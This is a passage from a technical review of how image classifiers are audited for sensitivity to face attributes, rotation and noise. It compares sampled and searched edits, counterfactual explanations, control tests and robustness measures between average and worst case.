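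These values are too large to come directly from scores between 0 and 0.2, because a standard deviation can't be more than half the range. The researchers must have used other settings here or rescaled the scores. Either way, each step uses only the sign of the slope, so the two attributes in the lipstick example would still move equally far.

A more basic objection to the summary is that a classifier responding strongly to all 15 attributes would have the same standard deviation as one responding to none.

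### ZOOM scores the change at the end of the search

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures the classifier's output directly, which avoids the main weakness of SIA's score. Its method, ZOOM, also lets the auditor choose attributes by typing them. To add bangs, for example, ZOOM uses CLIP to compare the phrases "a face with bangs" and "a face", and converts the difference into a direction in the latent space of a face generator. A weight $w$ sets how far the face moves along that direction, and it can be positive or negative, like the strength $\lambda$ in the smile study.

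The search adjusts $w$ to reduce a loss with three parts. The first falls as the classifier's score moves towards the opposite of its original answer. The second discourages large changes to the picture's structure, and the third discourages changes to the true label, as judged by CLIP. Each step is proportional to the slope of this loss, so an attribute with a stronger effect on it moves faster.

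When the search for attribute $i$ ends, it has produced an edited picture $\hat{x}_i$. The sensitivity score is

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\big|$$

This formula has the same form as the mean absolute effect, but for each face ZOOM searches for the point at which the classifier is most wrong. The formula therefore averages values that are close to a maximum, so it is subject to the bias from choosing before averaging.

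ZOOM searches along each attribute separately, so the lipstick search doesn't affect the score for bangs. That score still depends on how far $w$ may go, how many steps the search takes and how well the search works.

### A longer or wider search gives a different answer

Luo and colleagues tested how many labels stay the same when the search can change several attributes at once. They used 10,000 generated faces for each of two classifiers. After 25 steps, 19.54% of the age classifier's labels were unchanged, and after 100 steps only 9.04% were. For a classifier that detects big lips, the share fell from 14.12% to 5.93%. In both cases, more than half of the labels that seemed stable after 25 steps had changed by step 100.

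The length of the search mattered even more for a classifier that the researchers had retrained on images edited by ZOOM. For big lips, the search flipped 0.81% of the retrained classifier's labels after 25 steps and 11.09% after 100. A tester who stopped after 25 steps would have concluded that the retraining had almost eliminated the problem.

The researchers also measured how the share of flipped labels changed as they added attributes to the search. The search started with bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and pointy nose.

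| What the search may use | Age classifier | Big-lips classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes | 61.95% | 83.47% |
| Beard added | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| Smiling added | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| Lipstick added | 90.96% | 94.07% |
| Same eight attributes, 200 steps | 92.91% | 94.87% |

Neither classifier changed between the rows. The flip rate for age rose by 29 points because the search had three more attributes, and by another two because it had more time. Adding lipstick to the search lowered the flip rate for big lips from 96.27% to 94.07%. As with the sixth attribute in AttGAN, the larger search must have missed some edits that the smaller one had found, so the drop isn't a real gain in robustness.

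The step rule also affected how many labels ZOOM flipped. With ordinary steps, it flipped 67.24% of the labels for age, 49.40% for gender and 36.33% for moustaches. With steps that used only the sign of the slope, as in SIA, it flipped 50.19%, 42.84% and 25.10%. The researchers suggest that fixed-length steps confine the search to a grid, where it can move back and forth around a good edit without reaching it. The sign-only search also changed the pictures less, so the two sets of results come from edits of different sizes.

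Luo's (2023) master's thesis, *Vision Model Diagnosis*, covers both methods and gives a more detailed record for an eyeglasses classifier. Luo ran Joshi and colleagues' attribute attack on 2,000 photographs, using the same 15 attributes each time and two step-size settings. The table shows the success rates.

| Search steps | Setting of 0.25/255 | Setting of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
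| 10 | 0.4% | 14.6% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 12.3% | 29.6% |
| 200 | 22.9% | 29.7% |

After 50 steps, attribute edits fool this classifier 3% of the time with the smaller setting and 28% of the time with the larger one. With the larger setting, the rate levels off at about 30%, as it ideally would before anyone quotes a result. With the smaller setting, the rate is still rising at 200 steps, so the last figure mostly reflects where the search stopped.

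These tests all let several attributes change together, whereas ZOOM's sensitivity scores come from changing one, so it is an inference that single-attribute scores behave similarly. They probably depend less on the number of steps, since a search with one weight to adjust should settle sooner than a search with eight. But a single-attribute search still has to find a strength for each face, and it can stop too early or get stuck. Anyone reporting such a score should therefore include the permitted range and the number of steps, and ideally show that the score has stopped rising.

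### What the charts leave out

Both methods normalise their scores and then plot them as a bar chart with one bar for each attribute. SIA divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which turns the bars into shares. This makes it easy to see which attribute comes first, but the chart no longer shows how large the effect is.

Suppose three attributes change one classifier's score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another's by 0.004, 0.002 and 0.002. Dividing each change by the sum for that classifier gives 50%, 25% and 25% for both. Their charts are therefore identical, even though the first classifier may be unusable and the second almost perfectly stable. The bars also depend on the list of attributes, because adding a fourth lowers the percentages for the other three.

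Normalising can even make an important attribute look less important. Suppose one attribute really changes the score by 0.3 and seven others have no effect, and the auditor keeps the worst of 100 trials with the same noise as before. Noise adds 0.125 to every score, so the search overstates all eight effects. The important attribute gets 0.425 and each of the others gets 0.125. After normalising, the important attribute's bar is only 33%, although it is responsible for all of the real effect, and each irrelevant attribute has a bar of nearly 10%.

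SIA and ZOOM both use absolute values, so they omit the direction of a change. SIA records how much an attack changed lipstick but not whether it added or removed it. When the smile score changes by 0.3, ZOOM doesn't record whether it rose or fell. An auditor looking for bias will usually want to know which group of people the classifier gets wrong, and in which direction.

Leaving out the absolute value wouldn't be enough to recover the direction of the effect. ZOOM pushes high scores down and low scores up, so the changes would largely cancel even if the attribute had a perfectly consistent effect. The auditor would also have to compare the change in the score with the sign of the weight. If adding bangs always makes a face look younger to the classifier, the score will rise when the weight is positive and fall when it is negative.

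### What the validation tests do support

Searching for bad cases suits the main purpose of these methods. Collecting and labelling a balanced set of test photographs is slow and expensive, so both papers present other ways to find the attributes that make a model fail. A ranked list of weak points helps a developer decide which kinds of pictures to collect next, even if the numbers behind it are too large. Random edits might also miss a failure that occurs only in a small part of the range.

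In places, however, the papers go further and make claims about reliance. Luo and colleagues write that SIA reveals dependencies between attributes and outputs, and the ZOOM paper says that its method brings out a model's intrinsic biases. It therefore matters whether the scores have passed a test of reliance.

ZOOM's main test used classifiers with a planted bias. To make an age classifier depend on bangs, the researchers trained it on pictures of 10,000 young people with bangs and 10,000 older people without them. They added only 100 young people without bangs and 100 older people with them. A classifier that used only bangs would be right on 99% of these pictures. ZOOM gave bangs the highest score, and it also found planted links between smiling and eyeglasses, beards and age, and pale skin and moustaches.

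This is good evidence that ZOOM can identify a dominant attribute, since the search could easily have favoured one that the generator happens to edit well instead. But the planted biases were very strong, so the correct attribute ranked far ahead of the others. Selection does the least harm in such cases, as in Smith and Winkler's simulations. Ordinary classifiers may respond to several attributes by similar amounts, and then a modest difference in how well the search works on each could change their order.

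The test can't show whether the size of a score is right, because nobody measured how much sampled changes to bangs affected the planted classifiers. Planting biases of different strengths could help check this. For example, with 1,000 exceptions in each group instead of 100, the bangs rule would be right on only 91% of the training pictures. A good measure of reliance should fall as the exceptions become more common and match the average effect of sampled edits at each level.

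Luo and colleagues also compared ZOOM with a search that used AttGAN, which learned its attributes from labelled photographs. Both searches ranked bangs first for the age classifier with the planted bias, but the size of the effect differed. In the thesis, the AttGAN chart's scale goes up to 0.9 in steps of 0.3 and the ZOOM chart's scale ends at 0.5, so bangs probably account for more than 60% of the total in the first chart and at most 50% in the second. The researchers attribute the difference to AttGAN's better separation of attributes, which leaves less leakage for the search to exploit. Both charts come from searched edits, so their agreement on the ranking doesn't test the effect of searching.

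In a user study with 34 participants, most people agreed that ZOOM's edits had left the true label unchanged. Agreement in the two groups was 94% and 91% for faces, and 90% and 88% for animals. Participants found it harder to tell edited pictures from real ones. They were right 62% and 72% of the time for faces, and about 51% of the time for animals, which is close to guessing. The study supports the claim that most of the flips are real mistakes, but it also suggests that roughly one in ten edits may have changed the true label, at least according to some participants.

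Later work by the same group shows that an audit doesn't always rank a planted attribute first. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMO, a method that removes the need for a list of attributes. It searches for damaging directions in the generator, then uses CLIP to name what changed. UMO ranked the planted attribute first for a gender classifier biased towards smiling and an eyeglasses classifier biased towards lipstick. For an age classifier biased towards bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second.

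Wang and colleagues explain that 85.82% of brown-haired people in the photo collection have the label "young", so the classifier may have learned a second, unplanned shortcut. That is possible, but most people in the collection have that label whatever their hair colour, and the classifier learned from a selection with equal numbers of young and older people. A sampling audit of hair colour could have shown whether brown hair is a real shortcut or just something that the search or CLIP tends to favour. The researchers also note that tests of this kind have no definitive right answer.

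UMO and ZOOM also agreed on several of the most important attributes for a classifier that separates cats from dogs, including eye colour, vertical pupils and pointed ears. UMO's top six attributes, from a list of 88, were the same with two different generators, so the ranking is less likely to reflect one generator's quirks. But all the methods search for edits that damage the classifier's performance, and all rely on CLIP, so they could share other errors.

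### Searching less

UMO reduces one source of bias by learning a small number of directions that have to work on many faces, instead of finding a new edit for each face. Accidental changes that fool the classifier on one face will mostly fail on others, so they have less influence on what the method learns. In the hair-colour example, choosing an edit for each picture gave 0.125, while choosing one edit for all of them gave 0.004. UMO lies somewhere between these two approaches because it still picks the most effective of its directions for each face during the search.

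In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient searches often produce adversarial noise, or change several features at once, when the auditor wanted one meaningful edit. Their newer method, DiDAE, calculates each edit in a single step instead of searching for it step by step. It moves one component of the picture's internal description to the edge of the range found in real pictures and generates the result. It then ranks the components by how many of these edits flip the classifier's prediction, counting only edits shown to have changed the intended component.

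The researchers tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 components. Rail tracks ranked high, with 40 verified flips, although tracks have nothing to do with which kind of car is in the picture. One round of retraining against this shortcut raised the average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The improvement is some evidence that the classifier had been relying on tracks in ordinary photographs, which a high search score alone can't show.

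A count of flips is also easier to interpret than a normalised bar, if the auditor reports the number of pictures tested. The count doesn't measure an average effect, because every edit goes to the edge of the range, where effects are likely to be large. Choosing the top few of 6,144 components also favours those that did well by luck. That bias is much smaller than the bias from choosing a separate edit for each picture, and the auditor could detect it by testing the chosen components on new pictures.

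## When does a flipped label show that the named attribute was responsible?

A flipped label shows that the edit changed something that affects the classifier's output, but that may not be the attribute the edit is named after. This problem affects both average sensitivity tests and worst-case searches, but it is worse in searches because they keep any edit that flips the label, whatever caused the flip.

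### Other causes of a flip

An edit to hair colour can flip a label in at least four other ways:

- The edit also changes another visible attribute, which is leakage. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, note that their diffusion model may change the hairstyle when the target is the smile.
- The editor reproduces the original badly. Many editors convert a photograph into a code and rebuild it, which can alter the picture before anyone edits it. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, show three faces whose reconstructions have a different profile, different eyes or different hair.
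- The edit adds adversarial noise, a fine pattern of pixel changes that people hardly notice but that strongly affects the classifier.
- The edit changes the true label, so the classifier is right to change its answer.

In a sampling audit, these side effects come from the editor and are the same for every classifier tested, so the auditor can reuse one set of human ratings of the edited pictures. In a search, the choice of edits depends partly on the classifier, so each classifier gets its own mix of side effects and needs its own ratings.

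A search can also end up changing the true label. If a smile detector is very good, the surest way to lower its score is to remove the smile. Unless the search prevents this, a larger share of a better classifier's flips will probably be correct.

A label flip caused by leakage doesn't show that dyeing someone's hair would fool the detector, though an attacker may not care what caused the flip.

### A hair-colour edit that moves the mouth

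Suppose a smile detector's score doesn't depend on hair, but falls by 0.1 for every pixel that the corners of the mouth drop. The original image scores 0.75, and the threshold for a smile is 0.5. An image editor can change the hair to five colours. Black and brown don't affect the mouth, red and grey lower its corners by one pixel, and blonde lowers them by three. The person is still clearly smiling in all five edited images.

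| | One colour at random | Search over all five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in score | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a flip | 20% | 100% |
| Effect of hair colour itself | 0 | 0 |

In both tests, the effect attributed to hair colour comes from the change in the mouth, and the search makes that effect look three times as large. Testing more faces wouldn't correct the error in either test if the editor moves every mouth in the same way. If the mouth moved up on some faces and down on others, the signed average effect would tend towards zero, but the search would still pick the colour that lowers the mouth most on each face.

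The same editor might also darken the skin around the eyes when it makes hair red. A search against an eyeglasses detector could then return red hair instead of blonde, and the tester would have to explain a different side effect.

### Rotation and pixel noise

*Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack with two parts that can run separately. An attribute manipulator changes a named property of the picture, and a noise generator makes small changes to the pixels. Both parts search for changes that raise the classifier's loss.

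One test used FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The attribute was rotation by up to 45 degrees either way, and the noise could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers say the manipulator adds no unintended adversarial noise because it rotates the picture geometrically instead of redrawing it with a generator. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary classifier and for two that had extra training.

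| Attack | Ordinary | Trained on attribute changes | Trained on pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 91.53% | 92.41% |
| Rotation only | 74.51% | 85.41% | 75.44% |
| Noise only | 7.37% | 12.98% | 51.90% |
| Both | 0.93% | 1.89% | 50.92% |

Rotation alone cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.86 percentage points, and noise alone cut it by 86 (the paper's text gives 85%). The combined attack cut it by 92 points, so calling it a rotation attack would attribute to rotation almost five times the drop it caused alone.

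The extra training suggests that weakness to rotation and weakness to noise are largely separate. Training on attribute changes raised accuracy by 11 points under rotation but only 6 under noise. Training on noise raised accuracy by 45 points under noise but only 1 under rotation.

Used separately, the two parts of the attack lower the ordinary classifier's accuracy by a total of 104.9 percentage points, but it labelled only 93.4% of the pictures correctly to begin with. So for at least 11.5% of the pictures, either part alone was enough to cause a mistake. When the combined attack flips one of these, there is no single right answer to how much of the flip is due to rotation.

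Gao and colleagues also tested a classifier that labels celebrity faces as male or female. Its accuracy fell from 95.65% to 88.30% when Joshi and colleagues' attribute attack searched over smiles, and to about 10% under pixel noise of at most 0.01. The editor had learned from photographs how to change smiles, so leakage or noise may account for part of even the smaller fall.

### Is a counterfactual explanation an adversarial example?

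A counterfactual explanation is a minimal change to an input that would have changed a model's decision, offered as a reason for that decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant. She learns that the bank's model would have accepted her if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. A common way to find such a change is to solve

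$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y^*\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the original input $x$ and the new one $x'$, $d'$ is the distance between the model's output and the desired output $y^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Attackers can use the same formula to find adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about whether the results differ in kind.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean to people. For example, an applicant can make sense of a change in salary but not of a list of altered pixel values.

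Freiesleben replies by imagining a classifier that is always right. The smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 9 would still be a counterfactual explanation for this classifier. But the classifier would have no adversarial examples, because it would never mislabel an image. So a counterfactual explanation, unlike an adversarial example, doesn't require a wrong label.

He also argues that an explanation should be as close as possible to the original, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. If the bank shows the applicant a successful version of her application that also changes her gender, she will think her gender mattered, even though it has no effect on the model. Leakage misleads people in the same way, because a viewer who sees new hair as well as a new smile can't tell which change flipped the label.

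The two methods can also produce the same result in practice. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied models with a linear score, $f(x) = \mathbf{w}^\top x + b$, whose decision changes when the score crosses zero. The shortest route to the boundary is

$$x' - x = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

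With suitable settings, a standard counterfactual method and an attack called DeepFool make the same change. If $\mathbf{w} = (2, 1)$ and an applicant's score is −5, both raise her first feature by 2 and her second by 1.

The paper also proves that two generator-based methods, one for explanations and one for attacks, solve the same problem if they share a generator and are allowed to change every feature. This matters most for image audits, which often search a generator's latent space, but the experiments used tabular data about income, bail and credit. In those experiments, methods of the same type ranked the features they changed in nearly the same order, with average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00.

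Jeanneret and colleagues accept that attacks and explanations have related goals, but consider an ordinary attack useless as an explanation because people can't see what it changed. Their method, ACE, runs the attack through a diffusion model, which adds a little noise to the picture and removes it again before the picture reaches the classifier. This filters out fine patterns, so the attack has to make larger, visible changes. ACE then restores the original picture outside the region that changed most. For smiles, the full procedure reduced the average number of changed attributes, as counted by a separate network, from 3.48 to 2.94, which is still about three attributes for an edit meant to be minimal. Some of those changes, such as an open mouth, may be part of a smile.

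*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) also uses a diffusion model, but adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, to help guide it. Goldwasser and Hooker explicitly combine the two ideas by attacking the latent code of a face generator. They expect the result to be meaningful as long as the latent space represents real pictures well.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that realism isn't enough to ensure that a changed image reveals a feature the classifier generally uses. The classifier's score can also dip by accident on realistic images, and a search for the smallest realistic change may find one of those dips instead.

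The disagreement continues in recent work. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, require counterfactuals to be plausible and based on concepts people can understand, so they add a layer of named concepts to the diffusion model to guide its edits. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, argue that the model itself should be judged by the quality of its explanations, and that a model with plausible counterfactuals can still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Finding one plausible edit that flips the label therefore reveals little about which other edits would flip it.

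Freiesleben's misclassification test identifies which flips are mistakes, but not what caused them. A tester needs to know both, as these examples of hair-colour edits show.

| | Hair colour caused the flip | Something else caused the flip |
|---|---|---|
| The new label is wrong | A smile detector misses a smile because the hair is darker | A smile detector misses a smile because of added pixel noise |
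| The new label is right | A blond-hair detector stops answering "blond" | A smile detector responds to a smile that the edit removed |

The top-left case is both an adversarial example and a good explanation, so calling an edit one doesn't rule out the other.

### Controls

A control repeats the test with one possible cause removed or measured separately. The table shows how five controls apply to the blonde edit from the earlier example.

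| Control | What it can rule out | Result for the blonde edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the picture without editing it | Faults in the reconstruction | No flip |
| Make a placebo edit of equal size | A reaction to any edit this large | No flip, if the placebo leaves the mouth alone |
| Ask people what changed | Visible leakage and changes to the true label | Raters may notice the lower mouth |
| Use a second generator | Quirks of the first generator | No flip, if the new generator leaves the mouth alone |
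| Try the edited picture on another classifier | Quirks of the classifier used in the search | Another flip, if this classifier also looks at the mouth |

Only the ratings and the second generator would reveal the problem. The other three would give the results a tester would expect if hair colour had caused the flip.

Rebuilding the picture splits the change in score into two parts. If $x_r$ is the reconstruction and $x'$ the edited picture,

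$$f(x') - f(x) = \big[f(x_r) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x') - f(x_r)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives the original image a score of 0.62, its reconstruction 0.53 and the edited image 0.48. The label flips, but reconstructing the face accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14 drop. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction can't catch errors that appear only when the generator moves away from the original image's latent code.

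A placebo edit makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the image in a random direction in the latent space. In a searched test, the placebo needs the same search budget as the real edit. If a search over hair colour flips 35% of labels and an equal search over random directions flips 30%, the 35% is weak evidence that hair colour was responsible. Matching the size of the two edits is difficult because distance in the latent space is a poor guide to it. Dash and colleagues' brightness baseline is similar to a placebo, although they didn't match its size to the other edits. It flipped nearly twice as many labels as the change to black hair.

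Human raters can only report what they can see and what the form asks about, so the earrings in the face-grid study went unrecorded. Automatic ratings have the same weakness. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, an edit that changed a face's predicted gender also removed the hair below the ears. Their attribute scores didn't capture this because they didn't include hair length.

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other attribute classifiers as automatic raters. If $f_b$ is the classifier that guided the edit and $f_1$ is another one, their relative change is

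$$\frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x_r)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x_r)}$$

To test this measure, they built a smile detector that also depended on arched eyebrows, by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier. On the face they show, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 with the original detector to 0.97 with the altered one. The generator was the same both times, so it can't have caused the difference by always moving the eyebrows with the smile. In general, though, the measure can't distinguish leakage in the generator from a feature that the classifier uses. Their 40 attribute classifiers also share every layer except the last, so adversarial noise that disturbs the shared layers could look like a change in several attributes.

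A second generator helps most when its training data differs as well as its design, because two generators trained on the same celebrity photographs may both have learned to associate makeup with long hair. ZOOM's comparison with AttGAN is a useful check on the editor, but both searches used the same classifier.

Bender and colleagues apply the last control by training a copy of the classifier to reproduce its outputs, starting from different random weights. The copy should share the original's general behavior but not all its accidental weaknesses. The table shows the share of successful flips that also worked on the copy for ACE, two other diffusion methods, and their own method, SCE. For the last two rows, they had planted a shortcut by adding a mark, similar to a copyright tag, that tended to appear with one of the two labels.

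| Classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, with tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Smiling, with tag (vision transformer) | 54.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 63.9% |

In the third row, DiME flipped the label on 88.5% of the pictures, but only about one in eight of those flips worked on the copy. All of these methods use a diffusion model to keep their edits realistic, so the result supports the argument that realism isn't enough. But SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier rather than on the original.

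A flip that works on the copy can still come from leakage. SCE's edits showed that the blond-hair classifier also changed its label when the face looked more male or female. A tester who only counted flips might have attributed these flips to hair colour.

Testing with real photographs avoids the need for a generator. ACE's edits suggested that frowning made a classifier more likely to call a young person old, so Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person before and after a frown, in the same setting. The label changed from "young" to "old". They also found that the smile classifier labelled someone with high cheekbones "smiling" when they weren't. Because the frown was real, it can't be an artefact of image editing, but one person isn't enough to show how often either mistake happens.

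## What does an average miss, and which measures lie between average and worst case?

An average over sampled edits can understate how much a classifier depends on an attribute, even when each edit changes only that attribute. A worst-case test can find failures that the average hides, but its result is the same whether one edit in a million breaks a prediction or nearly all of them do. Several measures between these extremes account for how common or how severe the failures are.

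### How an average can understate dependence

Opposite effects cancel in the signed average, as in the earlier beard example. The mean absolute effect shows that the attribute matters, but an auditor needs separate averages for each group, such as women and men, to see the direction of the effect in each.

An average can also dilute a strong effect in a small group. If a headscarf flips 60% of the labels for people over 80 and none for anyone else, and 2% of the faces belong to people over 80, the overall flip rate is only 1.2%. Reporting the flip rate for people over 80 separately would reveal the effect, but a sample of 1,000 faces contains only about 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 labels flip, the 95% Wilson interval for the group's flip rate is 39% to 78%.

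Some attributes matter only in combination. Suppose a face scores 0.8 with glasses, with a hat or with neither, but 0.4 with both. An audit that adds one accessory at a time to a bare face will find no effect. The auditor has to test the joint edit and calculate the interaction:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{glasses}) - f(\text{hat}) + f(\text{neither}) = 0.4 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.8 = -0.4$$

With 15 attributes, there are 105 pairs to test. Changing each attribute independently with probability one half in every picture requires fewer pictures than testing the pairs one at a time, because any given pair changes together in about a quarter of the edited pictures.

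Confident predictions can also hide an effect. Suppose the score is computed from an unbounded number, and an edit lowers that number by 2. With the standard S-shaped curve, a face that scores 0.99 falls only to 0.93, while one that scores 0.60 falls to 0.17 and changes label. An audit of broad, obvious smiles would therefore find a small effect and no flips. But a second change of the same size, perhaps from poor lighting, would lower the first face to 0.64, and a third would flip its label. Denton and colleagues found that borderline faces show such effects more clearly, but the simplest remedy is to average the change in the unbounded number instead of the score.

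A coarse sweep may miss the settings that cause failures. If a detector fails at every angle between 13 and 16 degrees, a sweep from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 10 finds no failures, although the detector gives a wrong label over 5% of the range. Steps of 3 degrees or less would be sure to find these failures. They might still miss narrower bands, since failing angles can be scattered, as they were in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

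The table shows which common refinements solve each problem.

| Problem | Mean absolute effect | Subgroup results | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects cancel | Yes | Yes, if the direction differs by group | No |
| A small group is diluted | No | Yes, if the auditor tests that group | No |
| Attributes matter only together | No | Only if some faces already have one of them | Only if the sweep changes both |
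| Predictions are very confident | No | Partly, if the groups are based on starting score | No |
| Failures occupy a narrow range | No | No | Yes, if the steps are small enough |

### The case for testing the worst case

A search for the most damaging edit can find all these kinds of failure if the edit family includes the edits that cause them. The tester doesn't have to guess which group or combination matters.

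This matters most when an adversary chooses the edit. If 1% of the permitted edits fool the classifier, an attacker who tries them at random needs 100 attempts on average, and a guided search usually needs fewer. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) propose measuring how common failures are, but concede that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when the adversary is effective.

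Rare failures can also be harmful without an adversary. A classifier with 99.999% accuracy makes about ten mistakes a day if it processes a million pictures daily. In a braking system, even one mistake may be unacceptable.

Finally, testers often don't know which edits will occur in use. For any picture and any distribution $D$ over the permitted edits,

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\,\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) = t(x)\big] \;\ge\; \min_{e}\,\mathbf{1}\big[y(e(x)) = t(x)\big]$$

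Worst-case accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any mix of edits, as long as the population of pictures stays the same. The detector that fails between 13 and 16 degrees is 95% accurate if the angles are spread evenly from −30 to 30 degrees. If someone mounts the camera at a tilt of 15 degrees, the detector may be wrong on almost every picture. This risk shows up in its worst-case accuracy, which is zero, but not in its average. The guarantee requires the true worst-case accuracy or a certified lower bound on it, because an attack may miss damaging edits.

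Improving the average can make the worst case worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks whose individual units responded less selectively to single categories. Lower selectivity raised one network's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures from 13.5% to 17%, but it made the networks more vulnerable to small pixel changes found by a search. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that training against searched pixel changes usually improves robustness to random ones too, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on unedited pictures. Training against random changes did not give the same protection against searched ones.

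These are strong reasons to run a worst-case test, but the result is often too pessimistic to guide a decision. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly fail sometimes, so the manufacturer needs to know how often before deciding whether to use it.

### The share of edits that keep the label

Han and colleagues measure how often the classifier gives the same label when random noise changes a picture:

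$$p(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[y(x + \epsilon) = y(x)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the pixels and $\sigma$ is its strength. Each picture's flip rate is $1 - p(x)$. Averaging this rate over pictures gives the ordinary flip rate under sampled noise, so the measure adds information about how the rate varies between pictures.

The direct way to estimate $p(x)$ is to draw random noise many times and count the unchanged labels. In Han and colleagues' tests, the estimate took about 10,000 draws per picture to settle. They also derived a shortcut that treats the classifier as linear near the picture. With two categories, it is

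$$p(x) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{g(x)}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ is the lead of the predicted category, $\nabla g$ is its slope with respect to the pixels, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the lead is twice the denominator, about 97.7% of the noise leaves the label unchanged. A more accurate version averages the lead and slope over about five noisy copies of the picture. For 50 pictures, the paper's table of running times gives 20 minutes for random draws, 2 seconds for the simple shortcut and 6 seconds for the averaged one. The speed-ups stated in the text, 35 and 17 times, are much smaller than these times imply.

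The share varied a lot between categories. A CIFAR-10 network's labels were much more stable for frogs than for airplanes, and the most fragile pictures tended to show objects similar in colour to their background. The classifier's own confidence was a poor substitute for the measured share.

An auditor could adapt the shortcut to attribute edits by replacing pixel noise with random attribute values and using the slope with respect to those values. But a linear approximation can't represent a detector that fails at 15 degrees and recovers at 20, so the shortcut would miss such narrow failures.

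### Allowing a small share of failures

Robey and colleagues count a picture as correct if the classifier gets it right under all but a share $\rho$ of the edits:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathbb{P}_e\big(y(e(x)) = t(x)\big) \ge 1 - \rho\Big]$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, for example, a picture passes if at most 1% of edits fool the classifier. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 networks under small pixel changes. One was trained normally, one was trained on changes found by a search method called PGD, and one was trained with Robey and colleagues' method, which uses the worst few random changes.

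| Training | Unedited | Random changes | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | Searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against searched changes | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The ordinary network is 7 points more accurate than the PGD network under random changes, but 3 points worse at $\rho = 0.01$. The third network is the best at both tolerances and the worst under attack, so even a tolerance of 1% gives no assurance against an adversary. An adversary can search over thousands of pixel values together and find combinations that random noise almost never produces.

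The estimate also needs enough random edits. Robey and colleagues used 100 per picture to measure average accuracy. With 100 edits, a picture passes at $\rho = 0.01$ if at most one fools the classifier, so a picture with a true flip rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

A hard cut-off is difficult to train on, so their method uses the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of edits, known as the conditional value at risk:

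$$\text{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\max(0,\, \ell(e(x)) - \alpha)\big]\right\}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. If the loss is simply 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, a picture with flip probability $p$ gets $\min(1, p/\rho)$. A picture that flips under 2% of edits therefore scores 40% when $\rho$ is 5%, because flips make up two-fifths of its worst edits.

### From the mean to the maximum

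Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a family of measures with one adjustable number, $q$:

$$\lVert\ell\rVert_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(e(x))^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

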